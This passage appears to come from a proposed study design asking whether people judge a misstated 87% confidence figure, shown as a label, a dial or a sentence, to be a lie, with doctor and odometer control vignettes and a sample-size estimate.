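5. What is 87% a percentage of?

The fifth question is included because people may read a number on a dial differently from one in a sentence, and that alone might change how they judge it. Two more questions would get closer to assertion than the word "lie" does. One is whether the developer could fairly reply "I never said it was 87%." The other is whether somebody has to take the number back or only repair the system.

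Two further groups would show how participants use the word "lie". One would read about a doctor who says "I'm 87% sure" but is only 72% sure, and the other about the car dealer who winds back an odometer without saying anything. If participants call winding back the odometer a lie as often as the doctor's remark, they are probably using "lie" for any deception. They could well do so, since people already apply the word to pictures.

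Suppose instead that participants distinguish the doctor from the dealer. If they then call the label a lie about as often as the sentence, and clearly more often than the dial, while finding all three equally deceptive, they are treating the label as somebody's claim. If they call the sentence a lie clearly more often than either the label or the dial, they see the label as closer to a gauge. If they call the programming mistake a lie as often as the deliberate change, they mean by "lie" only that the number was wrong.

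With eight groups, the experiment would need about 1,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference such as 60% versus 75% in any one comparison. Ordinary participants could answer the questions about lying, but the experiment would need doctors for the question about trust, because they are the ones who discount the number. A doctor who has worked with such a system for a year may also no longer take its number as anyone's statement.
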